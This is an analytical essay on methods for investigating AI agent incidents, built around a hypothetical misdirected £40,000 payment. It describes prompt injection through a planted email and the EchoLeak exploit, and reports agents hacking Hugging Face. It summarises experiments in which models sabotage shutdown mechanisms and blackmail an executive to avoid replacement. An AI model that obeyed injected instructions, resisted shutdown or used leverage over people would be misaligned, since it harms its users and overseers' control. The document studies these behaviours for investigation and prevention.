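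The next search found the wreck within a week, in an area where the ships had already listened for its beacons. Tests on a recovered beacon indicated that the crash had damaged it. Welsh (2014) notes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled the area out.

This is good evidence that subjective probabilities can be useful for a unique past event, but weaker evidence that they would work for AI incidents. The wreck had to be inside the circle, whereas nobody can list every possible cause of a wrong payment. The searchers could also check the map by looking, but an investigator who gives H1 a probability of 73 per cent may never learn whether it was true.

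### Where the numbers come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the modern objections to using probabilities in court to Tribe in 1971. Several of these objections apply even more strongly to AI incidents.

The most obvious objection is to the priors. The 30 per cent for H1 was a guess, and another investigator might have said 10 or 50 per cent. The usual reply is to run a sensitivity analysis, which means trying the whole range of priors to see whether the conclusion changes. If H2 and H3 keep their relative sizes, a prior of 10 per cent for H1 leads to a posterior of 41 per cent, and a prior of 50 per cent leads to 86 per cent. Any prior for H1 above about 14 per cent gives a posterior above 50 per cent.

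The likelihoods deserve the same treatment, and the example's conclusion is less robust to changes in them. Under H3 the agent mistook an outdated entry for a current one, so it might well have described that entry as "the most recent details". If the likelihood under H3 is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the probability of H1 falls from 73 per cent to 50 per cent. The dispute about priors can distract people from likelihoods like this one, which matters at least as much and is easier to investigate.

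Taking the numbers from past cases would be better, but someone has to choose the cases. The prior for H1 could come from this agent's earlier payments, from all agents that run the same model, or from all agents that receive planted emails, and each would give a different answer. This reference class problem is especially bad for AI systems because a two-day-old model has almost no history, and its predecessor's record may not apply. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) acknowledges that the Flight 447 analysts still had to use judgement, even with nine earlier crashes to draw on. But investigators of AI incidents can sometimes estimate likelihoods by rerunning the system many times, which isn't possible with a plane crash.

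A more serious problem is that the true explanation may not be on the list. Bayes' rule divides 100 per cent among the listed hypotheses, so a hypothesis can look strong only because the true one is missing. The investigator could add "something else" with a prior of 10 per cent and reduce the other priors accordingly. But it is very hard to estimate how probable the evidence would be under an explanation that nobody has thought of. If that probability is 0.1, the posterior probability of H1 is 70 per cent, and if it is 0.8, the posterior is 57 per cent. Reporting that range seems more honest than picking a number inside it.

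Some recent tools for diagnosing agent failures allow for unlisted causes but don't assign them a probability. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, uses a "multi-cause or unknown" label when tests can't isolate the cause. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) includes an "other" category, and only three failures in its benchmark fell into it. That is encouraging for the kinds of failure in the benchmark, but a new model may fail in a way no earlier list covers.

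The last objection is false precision. A reader who sees "73 per cent" may assume that somebody measured something. Accident investigators often use words with defined ranges for this reason. In the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, Australia's transport accident investigator explains that the available evidence rarely allows mathematical probability to be the basis for a finding. It uses a scale developed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which includes these terms:

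| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely, or probable | 66% or more |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |

On this scale, H1 is "likely" at 73 per cent. Counting the agent's statement twice would have made it "very likely", and the higher likelihood under H3 would make it "about as likely as not". Words reduce the false precision, but the calculation still has to be right. Agencies also have to choose how probable a finding must be. The Parliament of Australia records the ATSB's explanation that it requires more than 66 per cent for the factors closest to an accident, compared with more than 50 per cent in civil courts. In the payment example, a useful finding would give the word, the range behind it and the input that most affects the result, which is how often an agent that misreads an old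 record would call it the most recent.

### Use on AI incidents

No published investigation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have assigned probabilities to rival explanations of a real AI incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say an investigator with deployment records can offer "probabilistic attribution", but they use only words, not numbers, to grade their own hypothetical case. They also say the field lacks a clear vocabulary for uncertainty.

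Real reports do contain other kinds of percentages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, estimates that the investigators' transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on a shared message board. Other doubts are expressed only in words. The investigators "cannot rule out" that agents altered some logs afterwards, and they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones, partly because they had to rely on error-prone AI agents for much of the analysis. Schum's method would turn these doubts into hit and false-positive rates, but it is hard to see what anyone could have based those numbers on in the investigators' six days at OpenAI.

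Automated tools mostly give a single answer. In *DeFA* (2026), a language model compares the plausible errors in a failed run, selects the decisive step and explains the choice. The result doesn't include a probability for the runner-up, so readers can't tell whether the choice was close.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, offer a more quantitative system for groups of AI agents and robots that cause harm together. It gives each participant a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1, reported as an interval that can widen when records are missing. The degrees measure how much the outcome depended on each participant. They are easy to mistake for probabilities, but they don't have to add up to 1, and they don't indicate which of several rival explanations is true. For example, if two commands were each enough to cause the harm, each gets a degree of one half, even if everyone is certain that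 both were given and that either would have sufficed.

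## The case for tracing contributing factors through the whole system

Even if H1, the planted email, explains why the agent chose the account, the disabled approval check also contributed to the loss. Many safety engineers think that most serious accidents have several causes, and that looking for one faulty component is misleading. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas, which everyone had believed impossible. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and the pressure rose until a reactor exploded. Until then, every protective device had worked as designed. Scientists had once tested the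 catalyst and found that it didn't react with ethylbenzene, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

Leveson distinguishes three levels of causes: the events that led directly to the loss, the conditions behind those events, and systemic factors such as production pressure or weak control over changes. Because systemic factors can contribute to many accidents, while the events are usually unique to one, Leveson expects the greatest benefit from correcting the systemic factors.

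### Three categories of factors for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues apply this way of thinking to AI agents. They sort contributing factors into three categories:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, and stay the same from task to task. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the software around the model. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
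- Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools and the available information. A customer-service agent might give generic advice because a limit on database requests kept it from seeing the customer's orders.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues mean visible flaws in its behaviour, and don't assume that it has a human-like mind.

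System and contextual factors produce cognitive errors, which lead directly to the incident. An explanation such as "the agent misread the record" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out whatever made the misreading likely.

The chain comes from human-factors research, which studies how working conditions lead people to make mistakes. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The adaptation to AI agents largely omits the last two. Ezell and colleagues list 46 possible factors, and none covers how a company supervises its agent. An investigator could enter the disabled check under scaffolding, but the manager's decision to disable it has no obvious place. Ezell and colleagues say the list isn't exhaustive, so the gap is easy to fill,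 but someone who used it as a checklist could miss half of the payment example.

Applied to the three hypotheses, the framework gives this:

| Hypothesis | System factor | Contextual factor | Cognitive error | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: planted email | The software didn't filter instructions out of emails | Outsiders could write to an inbox that the agent read | The agent took text in an email for a command from its user | Full inputs, filter logs, chain of thought |
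| H2: changed behaviour after the update | New training or feedback changed how the model handles payments | None needed | Could be any of the four | The provider's change log, the exact version, access to both versions |
| H3: misread old record | The system prompt didn't say which entry to prefer | The database held an outdated entry | The agent overlooked the entry's date | System prompt, the database's reply to the agent, chain of thought |

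According to Ezell and colleagues, change logs can help identify only system factors, while user prompts and tool details can help identify only contextual ones. The chain of thought, the agent's actions and the timestamps can help identify factors in all three categories. They recommend keeping complete logs for longer when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions.

They also try the framework on EchoLeak, the Copilot exploit. Public information was enough to name a factor in each category, but it didn't show whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. The two errors probably need different fixes, so Microsoft's customers couldn't judge from the public record whether its fix was adequate.

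### Fault trees

Categories help an investigator think of factors but don't show how they combined. To show that, the investigator can draw a fault tree, starting with the unwanted event and working down by asking what could have produced each event. An AND gate joins conditions that must all be present, and an OR gate joins alternatives that are each enough. The investigator stops at events that need no further breakdown, then reads off the combinations that would produce the unwanted event.

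```
£40,000 goes to the closed account
└─ AND
   ├─ The agent chooses the closed account
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ H1  It obeys the planted email
   │     ├─ H2  The updated model handles the task differently
   │     └─ H3  It misreads the old supplier record
   └─ Nobody stops the payment
      └─ OR
         ├─ The approval check is off
         └─ The check is on, but the reviewer approves the payment
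```

This tree contains six combinations that would lose the money. The evidence eliminates the three in which the check was on, leaving the investigator to choose among the other three. The tree also avoids the problem that the disabled check caused in the matrix of rival hypotheses, because rival explanations go under an OR gate and joint conditions go under an AND gate.

Some other diagrams cannot show competing explanations. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, another chapter of Johnson's handbook, charts a 1999 fire on the cargo ship *Nanticoke*. Either of two hot engine parts could have ignited the leaking fuel, but the chart had no equivalent of an OR gate, so it showed the generator as a whole as the source of ignition.

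Engineers mostly draw fault trees while they are designing a system, but investigators can use them after an accident. Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, reports hearing from Leveson that they were in wide use in the analysis of the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig accident. (Mylius has used language models to suggest causes for such trees from reports of AI incidents.)

Leveson nevertheless considers fault trees inadequate for modern systems, because they encourage analysts to look for components that failed. Software often contributes to an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended. At Moerdijk, an analyst looking for broken valves would have found none. Leveson's criticism is fair as applied to how people tend to use fault trees, but not to the notation itself, since an analyst can write "the outlet closes while gas is building up" in one of the boxes.

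### CAST: why the controls didn't work

Leveson's own method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), treats safety as a control problem. The controllers are people and software at every level, from the operator to the regulator, and they are supposed to keep the system within limits called safety constraints. Each controller acts on a model of the system's state, which can be wrong if feedback is missing or late. After an accident, the analyst asks why each controller failed to enforce the constraints.

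Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, work through the method on a case from the AI Incident Database. A health system used a model to choose patients for a programme for people with complex medical needs. Black patients in the programme turned out to be significantly sicker than white patients with the same risk score, which suggested that other Black patients who needed the programme were missing out. The analysis has five steps:

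1. Assemble the basic facts: the loss, the hazard, the constraint and the events. The constraint was that the system must enrol high-risk patients. The developers had trained the model to predict insurance costs as a substitute for medical need, but some groups use less care than they need.
2. Draw the control structure. Administrators approved the model, engineers trained it, the model enrolled some patients and referred others, and doctors decided on the referrals.
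3. Examine each controller's responsibilities, its part in the loss, and the reasons for what it did. The administrators had approved a model whose workings they couldn't see. The doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole. Nobody received feedback on how well the model worked in use, and the doctors and administrators had social and medical knowledge that the engineers lacked.
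5. Recommend changes, such as predicting the number of chronic conditions instead of the cost.

An inquiry into the algorithm alone would probably have found that it used a poor substitute for medical need, but not why nobody noticed. Walsh and Schulker also consider giving doctors more say in the decision, but point out that this would work only if the doctors didn't share the model's bias.

Hindsight misleads investigators most at the third step, because a decision that preceded a disaster looks foolish afterwards. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* advises investigators to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and to ask why each decision made sense at the time. Its main example is Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The pilots were using a chart that didn't show a changed taxi route. The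 airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline didn't pass it on to the pilots. The controller was tired and alone, doing two jobs that officials had said, but only verbally, should be done by two people. The overtime budget was too small to cover the staff shortage.

The same questions can be put to the payment example. Suppose that interviews produce the following answers:

| Controller | Responsibility | Part in the loss | Why it seemed reasonable |
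|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Keep the approval check running | Switched it off that morning | Hundreds of invoices were overdue, reviewers had approved every payment for a month, and the manager believed that the agent verified account numbers itself |
| Finance director | Decide who may change the setting | Let any manager change it alone | Nobody had ever switched the check off |
| IT department | Pass on news of model updates | Didn't tell the finance team | The provider's notice called the update routine |
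| Records clerk | Keep supplier details current | Left the old account in the database | Auditors needed it, and the clerk didn't know that the agent could read it |
| Model provider | Test updates before release | Released the update two days earlier | Unknown without the provider's help |

The fourth step reveals flaws that don't belong to any one person. The manager was wrong about what the agent verified, and no feedback would have corrected that belief. The director had no way of learning that the check was off. The company could require a second person's consent to disable the check, and could have it turn back on automatically at the end of the day.

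CAST produces these recommendations without explaining why the agent chose the account. The method also depends heavily on interviews. The official report on Moerdijk doesn't explain why the designers gave the operators so little automated help during a restart, and Leveson, working from that report years later, could only guess at some of management's reasons. The finance manager will remember the reasons best in the first few days, before anyone has assigned blame.

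### Why-Because Analysis: a test for every link

Ladkin's Why-Because Analysis is stricter about what counts as a cause. The analyst lists facts that may have played a part, picks out the accident, and works backwards from it, drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. Every arrow from A to B has to pass the Counterfactual Test: if A had not occurred and everything else had stayed the same, would B still have occurred? A is a "necessary causal factor" of B, or but-for cause, if the answer is no, but not if it is "yes" or "it could have".

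Analysts can also check for missing causes by asking, as Sanders does in *Why-Because Analysis*, whether the effect must occur if all the listed causes are present. In the payment example, the email's presence in the agent's context would fail this test, so the analyst would have to add a cause describing how this agent treats instructions in emails.

*An Example of Why-Because Analysis* applies the method to the 1993 crash of a Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw. The plane landed fast in a thunderstorm, and the pilots couldn't use any of its brakes for nine seconds. It ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank, killing a pilot and a passenger. Many of the causal links are easy to test. If the plane hadn't hit the bank, the pilot would almost certainly not have hit the cockpit interior, so the graph keeps the arrow between those events. Missing links can be found by checking the draft graph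 for "hanging root factors", which appear to have no cause but obviously do. The draft had no arrow leading to the passenger's fractures, for example, though they presumably came from hitting the cabin interior.

The counterfactual test fails in two places. The passenger died of carbon monoxide poisoning, but it is hard to say whether he would have survived without the gas, because removing the gas means removing the fire, and perhaps the impact and the whole accident. The analysis relies on the pathologist instead. The test also fails for the damage to the plane. The impact and the fire were each enough to damage it, so it would have been damaged even without the fire, and the test wrongly excludes the fire as a cause. The advice is to recognise such cases beforehand and establish the causes another way.

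The payment example has the same difficulty. The reviewers had approved every payment for a month, so the money could have gone out even with the check on, and the disabled check fails the Counterfactual Test. The reviewers' habit of approving everything also fails it, because the check was off and they never saw the payment. Yet correcting both would probably have saved the £40,000. An analyst who applied the test mechanically would leave both out of the graph, whereas the fault tree shows them as two ways the same safeguard could be ineffective. Formal theories of causation include attempts to handle such cases. The failed test is still useful because it shows that switching the check back on may achieve very little on its own.

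Even a simple version of this discipline can catch mistakes in official findings. In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer checked the "probable cause" statement for the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago and found that it left out something in the body of the report. They argue that the omission affected public discussion of the accident.

### Causes inferred from public reports

All of these methods require access to the system or the people who ran it. Researchers who study incidents in bulk usually have only news articles. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) developed a way to infer technical causes from these articles. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation, which the articles nearly always reveal. They then use earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge,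 to infer which technology the system used. From the goal, the technology and the earlier incidents, they infer likely causes of failure. They mark each label as either "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", and include the passage that supports it and an explanation.

In a first trial on 41 incidents, about 51 per cent of the labels were marked "potential". The share was probably higher for causes, because the total includes labels for goals. Earlier guesses could also reinforce later ones. If annotators have labelled several translation failures as potential cases of biased training data, the next failure will look like another such case, even though nobody has examined any of the systems. Marking labels as "potential" is a sensible precaution, but only if people who later count the labels keep that qualifier.

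Public reports also limit how precisely investigators can identify a cause. The AI Incident Database attributes the offensive remarks of a South Korean chatbot to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues note that better records might show, for example, whether the instructions given to human raters had biased their feedback. They also cite two accidents involving the same model of self-driving vehicle, one after the vehicle braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A coarse taxonomy could give both accidents the same label, even though they would require different repairs.

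Official forms may eventually supply better information, but they differ in how much they ask about causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template begins with open questions such as "What is the likely cause?" and leaves the root cause for the final report. The OECD's framework asks from the outset whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as overreliance and human error. The Commission's approach seems safer for a first report, because a reporter who has to tick a box that early may be guessing.

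### Too many factors, and where to stop

Critics often complain that factor lists produce hypotheses without ranking them. Pittaras and McGregor's annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each incident, and a company with a limited budget needs to know which to fix first. Ezell and colleagues would accept this description, since they present their framework as a way to generate hypotheses and find the records to test them. An investigator can then compare the hypotheses using a matrix or likelihoods. The complaint is valid when an investigator publishes the list of factors as the finding.

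The objection that anything can be a contributing factor is harder to answer. Ladkin describes a cyclist who sees smoke near home, hurries off without watching the road, and gets a puncture from some nails. A standard engineering definition says a cause is whatever "leads to" a failure, so under it the smoke caused the puncture, which Ladkin considers absurd. But the Counterfactual Test doesn't exclude the smoke either, because without the smoke the cyclist would have watched the road or not gone that way.

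Systemic factors raise a similar problem. According to the MIT slides, almost every accident involves operator error, flawed management decisions and problems with safety culture, among other things. If so, investigators will find these factors in almost every accident they study, and quite possibly in companies that have had no accident. Evidence of a poor safety culture would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and do little to explain why this payment went wrong.

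Leveson would presumably reply that the purpose is to prevent the next loss. That suggests including a factor if changing it would make similar incidents less likely. The rule that let one manager disable the check meets this criterion, but the smoke doesn't, because smoke has no regular connection with punctures. The criterion doesn't suit every inquiry, however. Ladkin points out that some investigations exist mainly to assign responsibility, and a court may care a great deal about a mistake that nobody is likely to repeat.

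Investigators also choose where to stop tracing causes. Ladkin defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor with no earlier cause "under the application of the stopping rule", so changing the rule changes the root cause. An inquiry into the payment could stop at the manager's decision, at the director's rule about settings, or at the budget that left finance with a backlog of invoices. Some methods set the stopping point in advance, such as SOL, a method from the nuclear industry in which investigators stop when they have answered every question on a checklist. That makes their reports more uniform, but it fixes the level of detail before anyone knows how much the incident requires.

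Ladkin recommends that investigators state their stopping rule and justify it. This is good advice, especially when the investigator has something to lose. A model provider might trace the loss to the check the customer disabled and stop there, while the customer might stop at the provider's update. Both could defend every arrow in their diagrams, and readers could see why the two reports blame different companies only if the stopping rules were stated.

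## The case for rerunning the system

To apply Ladkin's Counterfactual Test, an investigator asks whether an effect would still have occurred without a given cause. Air accident investigators can answer only by reasoning, but an AI agent is software and can be run again. If the records are good enough, an investigator can put the agent back in the situation it faced, remove the planted email and let it choose an account again. A replay is a rerun of a system from a recorded state, either unchanged or with one thing altered. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a single replay proves little, but the investigator can run a hundred.

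The DeepMind report *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) argues that observation alone can't answer many questions about why an agent acts as it does. One of its six examples is a maze with a reward at the end of one of two corridors. In the original mazes, the type of floor (grass or sand) always indicated which side held the reward. Two agents both found the reward at least 98 per cent of the time, so they looked equally competent. The analysts then moved the reward without changing the floor. One agent still found it almost every time, but the other found it only about half the time because it had learned to follow the floor.

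The payment example has the same structure, because the email and the supplier record contain the same account number. In a replay, the investigator can change a digit in the email's copy of the number and see which account the agent pays.

Déletang and colleagues worked with tiny grid worlds in which they controlled every random element. An agent that reads real mail and calls a real bank is much harder to restore. Four kinds of rerun are useful:

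| Rerun | What changes | Question in the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged replay | Nothing | How often does the agent choose the closed account from this starting point? |
| Input removal | One item in the agent's context | Does the planted email make the mistake more likely? |
| Model substitution | The version of the model | Did the update make the mistake more likely? |
| Resampling | The chain of thought from a chosen sentence onwards | Did that sentence influence the payment? |

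### Checking the replay first

An unchanged replay tests whether the investigator has restored the original situation. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. For each state, the restored copies all matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

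An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have trusted them. Comparing final results wouldn't have helped either, because the task's final grade was the same every time.

A mismatch can also be harmless. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. They required the printed output, the database changes and the test results to match, and 42 runs passed. When they reset the random number generator before each step, 68 passed. Most of the difference was cosmetic. When they ignored the printed output, 66 runs passed without the resets and 70 passed with them. But in four runs, the printed output and the test results matched while the database contents really differed.

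Investigators therefore have to decide which parts of the original run a rerun must reproduce. To measure how often the agent goes wrong, the company in the payment example needs the same text in the context and the same behaviour from the tools, but it doesn't need every random choice to come out the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that such exact replay may be unavailable for models that run on a provider's servers.

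### Removing the planted email

Suppose the company restores the agent to the moment after it had read its inbox and connects it to a dummy bank. In 100 unchanged replays, the agent pays the closed account 80 times. The investigator then deletes the planted email from the context and runs another 100 replays, in which the agent pays the closed account 60 times. The calculation is:

- Difference: 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points
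- Standard error: √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063
- 95 per cent interval: 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.063, or roughly 8 to 32 points

The email therefore raises the rate of wrong payments in this situation, probably by somewhere between 8 and 32 points on average. This is better evidence of the email's influence than anything in the transcript. But the agent also chose the closed account in 60 of the 100 runs without the email, so the mistake clearly doesn't require an attacker. H3, the misread supplier record, is the obvious explanation for those 60, and the investigator can test it by correcting the record and running the replays again. (What these rates imply about the one payment that actually went out is a separate and harder question.)

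The width of the interval depends on the number of runs. With 20 runs in each group and the same rates, it would stretch from about −8 to 48 points, and the investigator couldn't rule out that the email had no effect. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take more than 600 runs in each group. The interval covers only random variation between runs. It doesn't account for error from a badly restored context, and more runs won't remove that error.

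Deleting the email changes more than one thing. The context gets shorter, one fewer supplier has written in, and both the instruction and the account number disappear. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several more careful edits, which would look like this in the payment example:

- Replace the email with a harmless one of the same length. This shows whether the content matters.
- Keep the words the same but attribute them to a different source, such as the company's finance manager. This shows whether the agent cares who is speaking.
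- Insert the email into a run that never contained it. This shows whether the email can produce the mistake in other circumstances.

The investigator could also keep the account number and delete only the instruction. If the rate stays at 80, the agent was probably copying a number it happened to see rather than obeying the email.

### Allowing for a second chance

An agent may do better on a second attempt even if the investigator changes nothing. In the payment example, 20 of the 100 unchanged replays end with a correct payment. If an investigator edits one step, reruns the agent once and sees a correct payment, they have therefore learned very little about whether the edit caused it.

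*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests AI models as investigators of failed agent runs. A model reads the record of a run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The test restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. Because the agent might succeed on a rerun anyway, the test does the same with the original action, as a placebo, and subtracts that success rate from the first. On 62 failures from which the agents rarely recovered by themselves, the best of 13 models improved the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo. For five of the failures, no model proposed an action that repaired the run.

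*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule, which counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. That is reasonable when the remaining steps are an ordinary program that always gives the same result, but the rule would be far too easy to satisfy for the payment agent. *CausalFlow* also predicts the outcome where it can't rerun the later steps, and a prediction shouldn't count as a replay.

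Even a properly controlled repair doesn't establish the cause, and neither would switching the approval check back on. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the most effective place to intervene isn't necessarily where the failure began.

### When inputs interact

Removing inputs one at a time can hide their effects. *Why did my model do that*, a set of case studies from 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority, and the model disclosed this in the email in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35 per cent, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single change. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when the researchers removed several factors together. Changing the country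 from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect until they had removed several of the other factors.

The email and the old record could interact in the same way. If either alone is enough to mislead the agent, removing just one would make little difference, and an investigator who tested them separately might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. To avoid this mistake, the investigator can run all four combinations: both present, only the email, only the record, and neither.

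The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a step's effect over combinations of the other steps. This gives each step a fair share of the credit, but the average can hide the interaction that the investigator wanted to find. Shah has validated the method only on synthetic data.

### Testing a motive: the shutdown experiments

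Replays can also test rival explanations of a model's behaviour. Palisade Research had reported that some models, partway through a series of maths problems, sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. This looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested whether the models did this because their instructions conflicted and it was unclear which took priority.

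Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting problems and then submit its answers. At the third request, the model received a warning that the next one would shut the machine down. If it made that request, it would never submit its answers. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it made the next request immediately.

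| What they told the model | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

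OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

The last row is probably the most informative. A model that resists in order to survive should resist just as much after finishing its work, whereas one that resists in order to finish has no further reason to. The third row is less clear-cut, because a model with a survival drive could still obey an explicit order. That version also told the model to keep requesting problems, so it changed two things at once. The 7 per cent should also be read with care, because the strict definition counted trying to submit answers early as resisting.

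A critic commenting on the post objected that the results don't make the behaviour reassuring. A model that resists shutdown so that it can finish a task is following exactly the reasoning that worries people, and it could apply that reasoning to almost any task. Nanda's side distinguished a goal that a model takes from its instructions from one that it carries between situations, and thought the first much easier to control. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the behaviour is, but both could accept the results.

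Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. It confirms that the instruction's strength, clarity and position affect the result. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Palisade's clearer instructions didn't eliminate the resistance, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them in their own environment and found them less effective than their own. An investigator who had tested only one wording could have concluded either that clearer instructions eliminate the resistance or that they don't, depending on the wording.

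A stronger test of a motive predicts how behaviour should change as conditions change by degrees. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay on "model forensics", describes a coding task that required Kimi K2 Thinking to fix a large number of existing errors. In 13 per cent of runs, the model found a way round them. If it was avoiding effort, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. The company could similarly weaken the wording of the planted email in stages. If H1 is right, the rate of wrong payments should fall with each stage.

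*Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper behind the essay, uses six such environments. Nobody can look up the true motive, so the standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments. The paper reports no evidence that Kimi thought it was defying the user, but treats this result cautiously because a badly designed test would also have found none.

### Substituting the model version

To test H2, changed behaviour after the update, the investigator gives the old and new versions the same context and compares how often each pays the closed account. If the rates are similar, the update probably made little difference. Running both versions with and without the email would also show whether the update made the model more likely to obey planted instructions. This requires more runs, because the investigator is comparing two differences. With 100 runs in each of the four groups and rates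 like those above, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way.

Where the rerun starts affects the comparison. By the time of the payment, the context contains text written by the new version, which the old one might never have written. Starting both versions from the beginning of the task avoids this. But according to *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how agents manage their context, full reruns are costly and can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. The paper therefore keeps everything before the decision fixed. For H2, running both the full task and the decision alone would be sensible. If only the full rerun shows a difference, the update probably affected an earlier step, such as which records the agent opened.

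### Resampling the chain of thought

An investigator with the full chain of thought can restart the model partway through it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed the method on 20 solutions to difficult maths problems. At each sentence, they let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group they kept the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. They then compared the answers:

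importance of sentence S = D[answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that carried out calculations, because the plan usually determined which calculations followed.

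In the payment example, the investigator could rerun the agent repeatedly from the point just before it wrote that it was using "the most recent details". If the agent pays the closed account just as often when it gives some other reason, the stated reason probably had little influence.

A model can bring back an idea after an investigator removes it from the model's reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and called the number of attempts its "resilience". They studied a fictional scenario in which an office assistant, about to be replaced, learns an executive's secret, and some models respond with blackmail. Four models wrote sentences about their own survival while reasoning towards blackmail. These sentences were the easiest to eliminate, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed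 how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that formed a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues don't consider this result definitive, because the text may not reflect everything inside the model, but it is a good reason not to quote a sentence about survival as the model's motive.

Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hint to a multiple-choice question and chose chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. They then transplanted the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. A planted email could influence an agent's reasoning in the same gradual way, and an investigator looking for the moment when the agent "decided to obey" would miss that influence.

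The method takes a lot of compute. The maths solutions averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each sentence would take about 14,400 runs for one solution. The method also requires the raw chain of thought and a service that lets the investigator continue from the middle of it. *Why did my model do that* focuses on open-weight models because closed services permit fewer methods.

### What can spoil a replay

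The provider may have retired the model. The best remedy is for the provider to keep a copy and run the tests itself, preferably with an outsider watching. If that isn't possible, Déletang and colleagues suggest predicting the agent's behaviour from a population of similar agents. In their example, the analysts could answer confidently because there were only two possible kinds of agent and they had trained both. Déletang and colleagues warn that nobody can make such claims meaningfully without a suitable population. A sister model from the same provider might be suitable, but the investigator would have to show that the two models behave alike on similar payments.

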